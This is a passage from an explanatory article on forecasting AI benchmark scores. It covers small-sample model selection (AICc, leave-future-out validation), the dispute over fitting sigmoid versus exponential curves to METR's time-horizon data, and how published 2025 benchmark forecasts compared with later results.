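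That penalty is too small when there are few data points. The corrected version, AICc, adds

2p(p + 1) / (n - p - 1)

where n is the number of data points. The correction is negligible for hundreds of points but grows rapidly as n approaches p + 1, where the formula divides by zero. The count should include the variance of the noise if the fit estimates it. A three-parameter logistic then has p = 4 and needs at least six scores, one more than the minimum of five in the inclusion rule suggested earlier.

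Krakauer used the uncorrected AIC to choose among a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line for five benchmarks. Each S-curve had four parameters, and each benchmark's data was a running maximum with 7 to 10 points. Krakauer doesn't state how many parameters the line had or whether the counts include the noise variance. The table assumes the line has two parameters, a slope and an intercept. Each cell gives the value for the better S-curve, then for the line.

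| Benchmark | Points | AIC | AICc | AICc, counting the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 / 27.0 | 45.9 / 30.0 | 85.9 / 35.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 / 43.5 | 52.3 / 45.2 | 59.3 / 47.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 / 36.0 | 53.5 / 38.0 | 63.5 / 40.8 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 34.7 / 37.0 | 42.7 / 38.7 | 49.7 / 41.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 / 29.6 | 30.0 / 32.0 | 46.7 / 35.6 |

For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the AICc correction is 2 × 4 × 5 / (7 - 4 - 1) = 20 for the logistic but only 3 for the line. The logistic is slightly better under AIC, but the line is much better under AICc. The choice also reverses for HumanEval, a programming test. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic stays ahead by 2 points, but it falls 11 points behind if the noise variance counts as a parameter. An S-curve therefore wins on three of the five benchmarks under AIC, but on only one under AICc, or none if the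 noise variance is counted.

By this standard, seven or eight points are too few to justify a four-parameter curve. This doesn't mean that progress on these benchmarks was linear, since any rising line eventually passes 100%. The bend in GPQA Diamond's history may well be real. If Krakauer calculated AIC in the usual way for least squares, the line's sum of squared errors there is about eight times the logistic curve's, compared with only about twice on MMLU.

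We also can't tell from the data which S-curve is right. The AICs of the logistic and Gompertz curves differ by 0.2 on MMLU and 0.1 on GPQA Diamond. A difference of 0.1 means one curve is only 1.05 times as well supported as the other (exp(0.1/2)).

Both criteria also assume independent errors, but errors in running maxima are not independent. Seven records contain less information than seven independent scores, so even AICc may penalize the flexible curve too little. Some comparisons of competing fits to METR's time-horizon data use raw errors on the fitted data, which include no penalty for extra parameters.

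### Leaving out only the future

In leave-one-out validation, the tester removes each score in turn, fits the curve to all the others and predicts the missing one. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, point out that this is too optimistic for forecasting, for the same reason as deleting scores at random. They recommend leave-future-out validation, which rolls the origin forward as in the backtest, fitting the model to the first i observations and predicting the next M. The score for the whole history is

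sum of ln(probability density of the next M scores, given the first i)

with i rising from a chosen minimum to n - M. Higher is better here, because the formula has no minus sign.

Leave-one-out validation would make the Gompertz curve from the earlier example look about four times as accurate as it was at forecasting six months ahead. Suppose the tester has the invented benchmark's four scores from the start of 2024 to mid-2025 and removes the one for the start of 2025. A Gompertz curve through the other three gives 45.8% for that date, which is 1.7 points too low. But if the tester fits the curve to the first three scores and predicts the fourth, the prediction is about 76%, nearly 7 points too high.

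Requiring a minimum history is a bigger problem for benchmarks than for longer series. Bürkner and colleagues simulated series of 200 observations and required 25 before making the first prediction. If a benchmark has only eight records and the tester requires five before the first forecast, the tester can make only three forecasts of the next record, and therefore has to combine results from many benchmarks. Bürkner and colleagues recommend evaluating related series together so that the score accounts for their dependence. Much of their paper concerns a shortcut that avoids refitting slow models, but a tester with short histories can usually just refit the curves.

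### Signs of overfitting

**The ceiling jumps when the tester drops one score.** If the invented benchmark's score at the start of 2025 had been 46.0% instead of 47.5%, a difference of three questions on a 200-question test, the four scores would be 11.3%, 25.5%, 46.0% and 69.5%. A logistic curve through the first three scores has a ceiling of 82%, while one through the last three has a ceiling of 110%. Either forecast would mostly reflect luck on three questions.

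A ceiling above 100% is a warning in itself. Krakauer's Gompertz curve for HumanEval levels off at 104%.

**The likelihood profile is flat.** To profile the ceiling, the tester fixes it at a series of values, refits the other parameters each time and records the highest log-likelihood. When the profile is flat rather than sharply peaked, very different ceilings fit almost equally well, so the data don't identify the ceiling. An approximate 95% confidence interval contains every ceiling whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the profile's maximum.

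The earlier pair of curves, with ceilings of 95% and 60%, shows how flat a profile can be. Suppose the observed scores lie exactly on the 95% curve, and each has the sampling error of a 200-question test. With scores up to mid-2024, switching to the 60% curve lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.03. Adding the score from the start of 2025 increases the drop to about 1.6, which still leaves the 60% ceiling inside the interval. Refitting the rate and midpoint could only make the drop smaller.

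Simpson and Maclaren (2024), in *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models*, drew profiles for a Richards curve fitted to the recovery of a coral reef. The data covered more than a decade and included the levelling-off, so the ceiling was clear, with a 95% interval from 78.5% to 85.6% coral cover. But the interval for the growth rate covered a nearly tenfold range, and the one for the shape parameter ran from 0.13 to 1.28, so the data couldn't rule out a logistic curve even though they covered the whole S-curve. By contrast, a benchmark forecaster usually has a reasonable estimate of the growth rate and a poor one of the ceiling.

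Their paper also explains why the standard errors from fitting software can mislead. An interval of "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" always has an upper end, even when the data set no upper limit. An interval from a likelihood profile can extend without limit. In practice, it may stop at the edge of the range the analyst searched, and in that case the tester should report "no upper limit found".

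Forecasts can get worse as the fit improves. Benzekry, Lamont and colleagues (2014) found a clear case in *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth*, where they fitted growth models to lung tumours in 20 mice and breast tumours in 34. The generalized logistic, a form of the Richards curve, fitted both data sets most closely. They then compared forecasts from seven models with later measurements, counting a forecast as successful if it was within three standard deviations of measurement error from the measured value.

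| Model | Success on lung tumours | Success on breast tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized logistic | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Gompertz | 41.5% | 59.0% |
| Best model for that tumour | 44.5% | 83.8% |

The closest-fitting model forecast worst on both. To match the first few measurements, it often bent too early and predicted that growth was about to stop. The estimates had already shown this problem, since the standard error of the shape parameter averaged more than a thousand times the estimate. The model's success rate was high when it had many measurements.

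But the number of parameters was only part of the explanation. Two other three-parameter models forecast about as well as the two-parameter Gompertz. A tester should therefore compare held-out errors instead of rejecting a curve because of its parameter count.

### How long the history must be

As a first approximation, estimating a parameter gives better forecasts than fixing it in advance if the fixed value is wrong by more than the standard error of the estimate. Fixing the parameter introduces bias, while estimating it adds variance, and the two have equal effects on the squared forecast error when the fixed value is wrong by exactly one standard error.

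The table applies this to the invented benchmark, using a logistic curve with all three parameters free and assuming half-yearly scores from mid-2023 with independent errors of 3 points each.

| Last score in the history | Number of scores | Standard error of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% (start of 2025) | 4 | 83 points |
| 69.5% (mid-2025) | 5 | 19 points |
| 83.7% (start of 2026) | 6 | 7.5 points |
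| 90.5% (mid-2026) | 7 | 4.1 points |
| 93.3% (start of 2027) | 8 | 2.8 points |

The log-odds line fixes the ceiling at 100%, which is 5 points too high here. The growth curve therefore becomes more accurate than the line only in mid-2026, when the benchmark has already passed 90% and its saturation date no longer needs forecasting. On a benchmark with the same timing but a true ceiling of 62%, the fixed ceiling is 38 points too high, and the growth curve is more accurate from mid-2025. The earlier comparison of eight benchmarks shows the same pattern, with the growth curve doing slightly worse on seven and far better on the one that stalled.

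The approximation assumes small errors, so the first rows are only a rough guide. A simulation gives a better answer and can include the complications of real histories:

1. Draw a true curve from a varied list that includes logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves and some that stall early. Take the ranges of their parameters from benchmarks that were available before the forecast origin.
2. Draw release dates, give each model a score with realistic noise, and keep only the records.
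3. Fit the simple and flexible curves to the first four records and forecast the scores 6 and 12 months later. Repeat with five records, six and so on.
4. After thousands of simulated benchmarks, average the forecast errors for each length of history. Average them separately by the latest frontier score, because eight records below 20% reveal less about the ceiling than five that reach 80%.
5. Find the length at which the flexible curve's average error falls below the simple curve's.

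The result depends on the list of true curves in step 1. If they are all logistic, the Richards curve's extra parameter can only fit noise. If most are strongly lopsided, the Richards curve will forecast better than the logistic even from a short history. The tester should therefore report the result for several lists and check it against a backtest on real benchmarks.

### Fixing parameters and borrowing information

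The easiest remedy is to fix any parameter whose value the forecaster already knows, such as the guessing floor on GPQA Diamond. If Krakauer's logistic fitted equally well with the floor fixed at 25%, it would have one parameter fewer, and its AICc would fall from 30.0 to 20.7. Even with the noise variance counted as a parameter, its AICc would be 28.0, compared with 35.6 for the line. The real fit would be somewhat worse with a fixed floor, but the example shows how much one unnecessary parameter can raise AICc in a history of eight points.

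Fixing the ceiling based on known errors in the questions is riskier, because estimates of the error rate can be revised. On FrontierMath, the revision would have moved a fixed ceiling from 93% to 57%. A fixed ceiling also leaves uncertainty about the ceiling out of the forecast ranges. Drawing the ceiling from a range of plausible values in each simulation is safer.

An informative prior is a probability distribution for a parameter, based on outside knowledge. The forecaster combines it with the benchmark's own scores. Benzekry and colleagues learned priors from half of their mice and used them to forecast tumour growth in the other half from three measurements. For lung tumours, the success rate of a two-parameter model over the rest of the growth curve rose from 14.9% to 62.7%. Models with three parameters mostly gained little, and some did worse, because their parameters varied so much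 between mice that the group average was a poor guide.

Vaghi, Rodallec and colleagues (2020), in *Population modeling of tumor growth curves and the reduced Gompertz model*, estimated a tumour's age from its last three measurements, using priors from the group of mice. The two parameters of the Gompertz curve were closely related across mice, so the reduced model estimates only one per animal. For breast tumours, this model's average error was 12.2% with the priors and 78% without them. Using the priors also cut the average width of the 95% ranges from 210 days to 15.6.

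Priors learned from other benchmarks are unlikely to improve forecasts as much. The mice in each group had the same kind of tumour, while benchmarks differ in subject, difficulty and number of faulty questions. The priors in both studies also came from complete growth curves, which in a backtest would leak scores from after the forecast date.

**Pooling** is a simple way to share information between benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark's own scores give a ceiling of 80% with a standard error of 10 points. Similar benchmarks have ceilings that average 95%, with a standard deviation of 3. The forecaster weights each value by one over its squared uncertainty:

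pooled ceiling = (80/10² + 95/3²) / (1/10² + 1/3²) = 93.8%

*AI Cartography* (2026) uses the same weighting to average repeated estimates of AI models' abilities. Here the benchmark's own estimate gets only 8% of the weight, and the pooled standard error is 2.9 points.

That result is sensible if the benchmark is like the others, but if it stalls at 80%, the forecast is wrong by almost five standard errors. The benchmark's own scores will eventually correct the forecast, but slowly. When the error in the ceiling estimated from those scores alone has fallen to 3 points, the pooled ceiling is still 87.5%.

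Pooling is riskiest when the group contains only benchmarks that saturated, because their ceilings will be too high and too similar. Including benchmarks where scores stalled widens the spread of ceilings. If the group average stayed at 95% but the spread were 12 points, the pooled ceiling would be 86.1%.

Another option is to allow for two kinds of benchmark. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance that this one belongs to a group that stalls, with ceilings around 65% and a spread of 15 points. A ceiling estimate of 80% with an error of 10 points raises that probability only to 11%, but the same estimate with an error of 3 points raises it to 91%. The forecast therefore stays close to the main group until the evidence is strong, and can then move away quickly.

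The choice of group also needs evidence. Grouping benchmarks by age and number of questions is a reasonable start, given the regression by Akhtar and colleagues, in which task format had no strong effect. However, their results describe which benchmarks had saturated, not the scores at which they level off.

Correlated scores alone don't justify pooling ceilings. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) hid half the scores in a table of 54 benchmark metrics and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that benchmarks share a lot of information about existing models. But two benchmarks can rank models identically and still level off at different scores if one has more faulty questions.

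### When the rigid curve is wrong

A curve with few parameters can also fail, and its narrow forecast ranges can make the failure hard to see. Suppose a benchmark follows a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 95%, a rate of 1.5 and its steepest growth at the start of 2025. Its half-yearly scores from then on are 34.9%, 59.2% and 76.0%. A logistic curve passes exactly through all three and levels off at 87.5%. A forecaster using it at the start of 2026 would predict that scores will never reach 90%, but they do so that December. The error arises because a logistic curve levels off as quickly as it took off, while a Gompertz curve levels off more slowly. More precise scores would only make the forecaster more confident in the wrong ceiling.

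Vaghi and colleagues found that the logistic curve failed to describe 833 tumour measurements from 94 mice, while the Gompertz curve fitted them very well. *Classical mathematical models for prediction of response to chemotherapy and immunotherapy* compared six models on data from 1,472 cancer patients. When the researchers fitted only the early measurements, the Gompertz model and a general form of the Bertalanffy growth model had the lowest average forecast errors.

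In the mouse study, the logistic and Gompertz curves had the same number of parameters, so the improvement came from a better shape, not greater flexibility. A forecaster can often get the same benefit by trying several three-parameter curves, or averaging their forecasts, without estimating β from only a few scores.

Changes in the fitted ceiling over time can help distinguish a rigid curve from an overfitted one. On the Gompertz benchmark, a logistic curve through the three latest scores has a ceiling of 72% in mid-2025, 88% at the start of 2026 and 93% in mid-2026. A ceiling that keeps moving in one direction, as here, suggests that the curve has the wrong shape, while one that jumps up and down suggests that the curve is following noise. Either pattern can arise by chance with only three or four refits, so the tester should look for it across many benchmarks before changing the curve.

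## The dispute over fitting a sigmoid to METR's time-horizon data

In February 2026, three researchers fitted a three-parameter sigmoid to 15 data points from METR's time-horizon data and concluded that AI progress had passed its midpoint the previous June. METR had fitted an exponential to its data. Both curves can be compared with results from models released soon afterward, which neither side had used.

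### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated it from 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. Skilled professionals worked through most of the tasks against the clock, and each model tried each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted this curve to each model's results:

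probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(-β(ln h - ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths. The dispute is about the curve fitted to the horizons of successive models over time.

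*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures that put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. A curve through those two points has a β of 0.81. On this curve, GPT-5 has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

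Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no fixed upper limit. Kwa and colleagues note that a sufficiently general AI could have an infinite time horizon. A forecaster who fits a sigmoid to horizons therefore has to estimate the ceiling from the data alone.

### METR's reasons for an exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which is equivalent to fitting an exponential curve with two parameters. The curve fitted closely, with an R² of 0.98, and showed the horizon doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. They had only 12 frontier models from six years, and they put little confidence in a faster trend for 2024–2025 because it was based on seven models.

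METR explains its choice of curve in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the original data much worse. METR calls a logistic curve a "poor fit" because growth in the horizon had shown no sign of slowing. It adds that small differences in the early data can produce very different predicted ceilings, which is the overfitting problem described in the previous section.

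A logistic curve far below its ceiling can match the same points about as well as an exponential, so "poor fit" isn't quite the right description. METR's second argument is stronger.

### A sigmoid with its midpoint in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, uses the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The paper's sigmoid has its midpoint on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error on these models is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of the errors suggests, the typical miss is about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

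The midpoint also implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours, twice the horizon on that date. METR's original estimates on either side of that date were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, in which an AI system's time horizon is the product of its base capability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. In the model, the midpoint was November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. The researchers proved that a product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential for a long time, as each new technology takes over from one that is levelling off, and that it flattens after the last one matures. The second model's curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. This plateau depends on no further breakthrough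 arriving, and the researchers left the question of whether one will arrive to others.

They said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. But in their abstract they go further and argue that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods. Showing that a second curve also fits the data is enough to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, but not that the data fail to support exponential growth.

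Ge and colleagues also describe METR's position differently from how METR describes it on its own page. By their account, an appendix to the 2025 paper put the sigmoid's midpoint far in the future, and METR used this to rule out a plateau soon. On its page, METR gives no midpoint and avoids the logistic because the fit is unstable. If METR is right, two teams with somewhat different data or methods could easily get midpoints years apart. The new fit is therefore evidence for METR's reason for avoiding the logistic, and it also challenges anyone who had ruled out a plateau.

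### Why 27 against 340 is not a fair comparison

Both errors measure fit, not forecast accuracy. With 15 data points, AICc would add a penalty of about 4 for the sigmoid's extra parameter, much less than the difference of 38 that the squared errors, taken at face value, would produce.

The larger problem is that the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimise errors in the horizon itself, then scored both curves on that measure.

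On that measure, a curve's score depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% miss on GPT-5 is about 14 minutes and adds 188 to the total squared error. A curve that put GPT-2's two-second horizon ten times too high would add only 0.09. The exponential's total squared error is about 5,100 (15 × 340), so a 71-minute miss on one recent model could account for all of it.

These errors reveal little about the shape of growth, as another row in the same comparison shows. The researchers also tried their two-part model with exponentials in place of sigmoids. If the reasoning boost is set to zero, that model becomes a simple exponential, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve, mainly because the researchers fitted it to the AI models' success on individual tasks instead of to the horizons.

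Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason. A fairer comparison would fit both curves to the logarithms of the time horizons, then fit both to the horizons in minutes, and test each pair on later models.

### Four curves that agree about the past

A Bayesian reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong avoided this problem by fitting four trajectories to the same task results in the same way. One trajectory was exponential, two grew faster, and the fourth levelled off. The reanalysis used METR's revised data, up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It also gave each task its own difficulty, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

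The four trajectories had almost the same leave-one-out scores, at most about 6 points apart, and the same Brier score of 0.067, but their forecasts were very different. The levelling-off curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three were certain to reach it eventually. For a much longer horizon, 125 years at 80% success, an equal mix of the two fastest curves gave an average date of April 2031. The exponential gave a date about 1.7 years later.

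These scores are weak evidence that the four trajectories are equally good at forecasting. The analysis let each model's ability differ from the trend. If the leave-one-out procedure removed one task result at a time, as is usual, the model's other results would still indicate its ability, so the choice of trajectory would hardly affect the prediction. The Brier score also measures predictions of success on tasks, not of future horizons. A better test would be leave-future-out validation, which would fit each trajectory without any results from later models and then check its predictions for those models.

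Someone replying from METR's side pointed out that METR's data go back to 2019 and guessed that the exponential and a slightly faster curve would fit the whole period best. The analyst then refitted all four trajectories to the full data. Their scores differed by at most about 3 points, so the longer history did not clearly favor any of them either, though a single smooth curve did not fit a visible bend in the trend well.

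A statistician who works with METR raised a different concern. Some tasks have only an estimated human completion time, because nobody completed them under test conditions. By his rough count, only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured time. The newest models' horizons depend most on these 30 tasks.

### How the curves did on later models

The sigmoid had already failed its first test when the paper came out, because Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was nearly 40% above the implied ceiling. METR added Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the model is not among the 15. Its horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure also quoted in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from early January. This is the cleanest comparison because METR measured the model on the same version of the task set.

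Later comparisons need an adjustment because METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical method. To favor the sigmoid, the table below raises its ceiling by the full 55%, to 5.4 hours, and treats the curve as having already reached it.

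The two exponentials start from GPT-5's revised horizon of about 3 hours, which Lee (2026) gives in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. One uses the doubling time from METR's 2025 paper, and the other uses the rate METR published in January 2026.

| Model | Released | METR's estimate | Sigmoid's ceiling | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
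| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.6 hours | 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) | 5.4 hours | 5.5 hours | 12.4 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours | 5.4 hours | 6.8 hours | 19.9 hours |

The slower exponential was barely more accurate than the sigmoid. Both were too low by a factor of about 1.9 on average, while the faster exponential was off by a factor of 1.2. The results for these models are therefore closer to the faster growth that METR's researchers had noticed but didn't trust than to the seven-month doubling time from METR's original paper. The faster rate had an advantage, though, because METR estimated it from data that included models released in late 2025.

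Three models are also a small sample, and their errors are related. Kwa and colleagues warn that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. Opus 4.6 alone would not rule out the raised ceiling, since its interval starts at 5 hours. The case against the sigmoid depends on the whole sequence, including Opus 4.5's result on the original tasks.

These results refute the fitted plateau of three and a half hours, and with it the June 2025 midpoint, but growth could still level off at a higher value. A logistic curve that reached 16 hours in April 2026 without passing its midpoint would need a ceiling of at least 32 hours, and the data would be just as consistent with a ceiling of 100 or 1,000 hours.

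The two-part model also forecast early 2026 poorly, to the extent that it followed METR's slower exponential. Its main prediction was a plateau after July, but by then METR's task set could no longer measure the best models.

### The limits of METR's task set

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of how much further the model's abilities extended. As a result, the interval for its horizon runs from less than half the central estimate to more than five times that estimate. Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

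METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The model's estimate was right at that limit, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon at the time, though METR says such gaps can also result from its limited capacity to run evaluations.

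The 80% horizon gives some evidence from further inside the measurable range. It was 25 minutes for GPT-5 and about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Even if GPT-5's figure is raised by 55% to allow for the new tasks, the 80% horizon grew about sixfold in eight months. This makes it less likely that the growth came only from a few very long tasks, though it isn't independent confirmation, because METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve.

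METR replaced the old task set in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new evaluations of public models. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, which counts against a general plateau in mid-2026. The models did less well where success depends on judgement. For example, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

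The growth rate is more certain than any individual horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much more sensitive, rising by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were counted. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

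Even an accurate horizon may not rise in step with ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI increases with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so much of the growth in that period was in the range where difficulty barely increases. If ability had kept rising at a constant rate, growth in the horizon should have slowed afterwards, but it sped up.

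A separate dispute concerns how far the trend carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal company data and estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. A sigmoid might describe such work better than it described METR's tasks, but a few months of data aren't enough to show that.

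### "The Sigmoids Won't Save You"

The writer Scott Alexander made the best-known criticism of the Wharton team's fit in May 2026, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten. He ranked the fit first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids, ahead of forecasts that solar power would soon level off and that falling birth rates would soon stabilise. He accepts that every exponential must end, but objects to assuming that it ends when someone happens to analyse the data.

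This is a fair criticism of the claim that the midpoint had already passed. It applies less to the paper as a whole, which presented the sigmoid as an alternative and proposed using later data to choose between the forecasts. The paper's warning about fragility was also partly right, because METR's original exponential missed the next models' time horizons by almost as much as the sigmoid did.

For people who don't understand what drives a trend, Alexander proposes a default called Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

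x / (T + x)

He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes T about seven years. The chance of a change within two years is then 2/9, or 22%, so even his own default allows a considerable chance of a slowdown.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. The faster growth in METR's data began around the release of the first reasoning models, in September 2024. Counting from then, the trend was about 1.65 years old when Alexander wrote, and the same formula gives a 55% chance that it changes within two years. The rule estimates only how long a trend will last, so the change could be an acceleration as easily as a plateau.

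## How published benchmark forecasts compared with later scores

Forecasters have tried to predict both METR's time horizons and scores on ordinary benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, several groups forecast the benchmark scores that AI models would reach by the end of that year, and those forecasts can now be compared with the actual scores.

### A backtest and three forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues, whose February 2025 study supplied several earlier examples, tested their method on past data before using it. They compared six routes to a benchmark score. Each route starts from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it, and reaches the score in one of three ways:

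- directly, through a sigmoid;
- through the model's Elo rating, which depends on how often people prefer its answers to another model's;
- through a common capability factor, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models.

If a rating or factor rises steadily, the benchmark score predicted from it still follows a logistic curve over time. But forecasting in two steps can help because the second step can use data from every rated model, while a frontier score uses only the models that set records.

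The backtest used 38 models and the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. It used an expanding window with three splits. These were the errors for frontier models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Route | Error | Skill against the first route |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid in the release date alone | 0.125 | – |
| Through Elo ratings | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| Through the common factor | 0.082 | 0.34 |

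The plain growth curve did worst of the three methods. But few of the 38 models were at the frontier, and the same models appear on all six benchmarks, so the benchmarks' errors may be correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the six benchmarks provide less information than two independent ones would, and the 0.013 gap between the two indirect methods could easily be due to chance.

For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then scores from Elo ratings. The leaderboard left out closed models, which had Elo ratings and held most of the records. The forecasts also concerned AI agents that repair software, attack computer systems or do research, while the leaderboard's tests consist mostly of questions. The backtest therefore supported the general approach more than it supported these particular forecasts.

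### The results at the end of 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, covered the same three benchmarks. Epoch AI reports the survey's results alongside the benchmark scores at the time of the forecasts (the no-change column below) and at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | No change | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
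| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

RE-Bench scores aren't percentages. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a solution by human experts.

Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Over those two benchmarks, their skill against the no-change forecast was 0.61, compared with 0.52 for the survey. On RE-Bench, they predicted less than a quarter of the actual rise, while the survey's forecast was almost exactly right.

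The RE-Bench comparison is unclear because the forecast of 0.73 assumed agents with little tuning, and the result came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) later reported a score of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, which would reduce the miss from 0.40 to 0.31. The forecast was clearly too low for the best published result, but the comparison doesn't show how far off it was for a lightly tuned agent.

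On SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 87% for the best available scaffold and 54% for a simple one. Epoch AI measured 73% for Gemini 3 Pro in its own runs, while Google DeepMind reports 76.2%. Epoch AI's setup may be better than the simple scaffold of early 2025, but the 54% forecast was probably still much too low. Pimpale and colleagues seem to have overestimated how much the choice of scaffold would matter.

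One possible reason for the overshoot at the top is that the study fixed the ceiling at 100%. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. Multiplying the forecast of 87% by a ceiling of 93% gives the actual score of 80.9%, but the match is a coincidence. A curve refitted with a lower ceiling would also be steeper, which would undo part of the correction. Epoch AI also doubts that faulty questions kept scores near 80%, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in its runs.

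### What three outcomes can show

On all three benchmarks, the forecasts were more accurate than predicting no change in scores. If the benchmarks were independent, a method no better than predicting no change would still get this result one time in eight. The chance is higher here because the same new models raised all three scores.

In the backtest, the Elo route had an error of 9.5 points. The two misses on percentage benchmarks were 6 and 16 points, an average of 11, so the backtest was a reasonable guide to the method's accuracy on new tasks nearly a year ahead. But with only two misses, that average could easily have been 5 or 20.

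Three outcomes are too few to show that the method is biased. One forecast was too high and two were too low, a split that an unbiased method would often produce. The study warned that its forecasts might be too conservative because they ignored recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. The results on Cybench and RE-Bench fit that explanation, but the result on SWE-bench Verified doesn't.

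The later scores also cannot test the stated ranges. The 95% range for matching human experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, near the early end of that range, matched the experts on both of its published scores. One outcome inside a range of almost eight years is little evidence about calibration.

### What the survey forecasters got right and wrong

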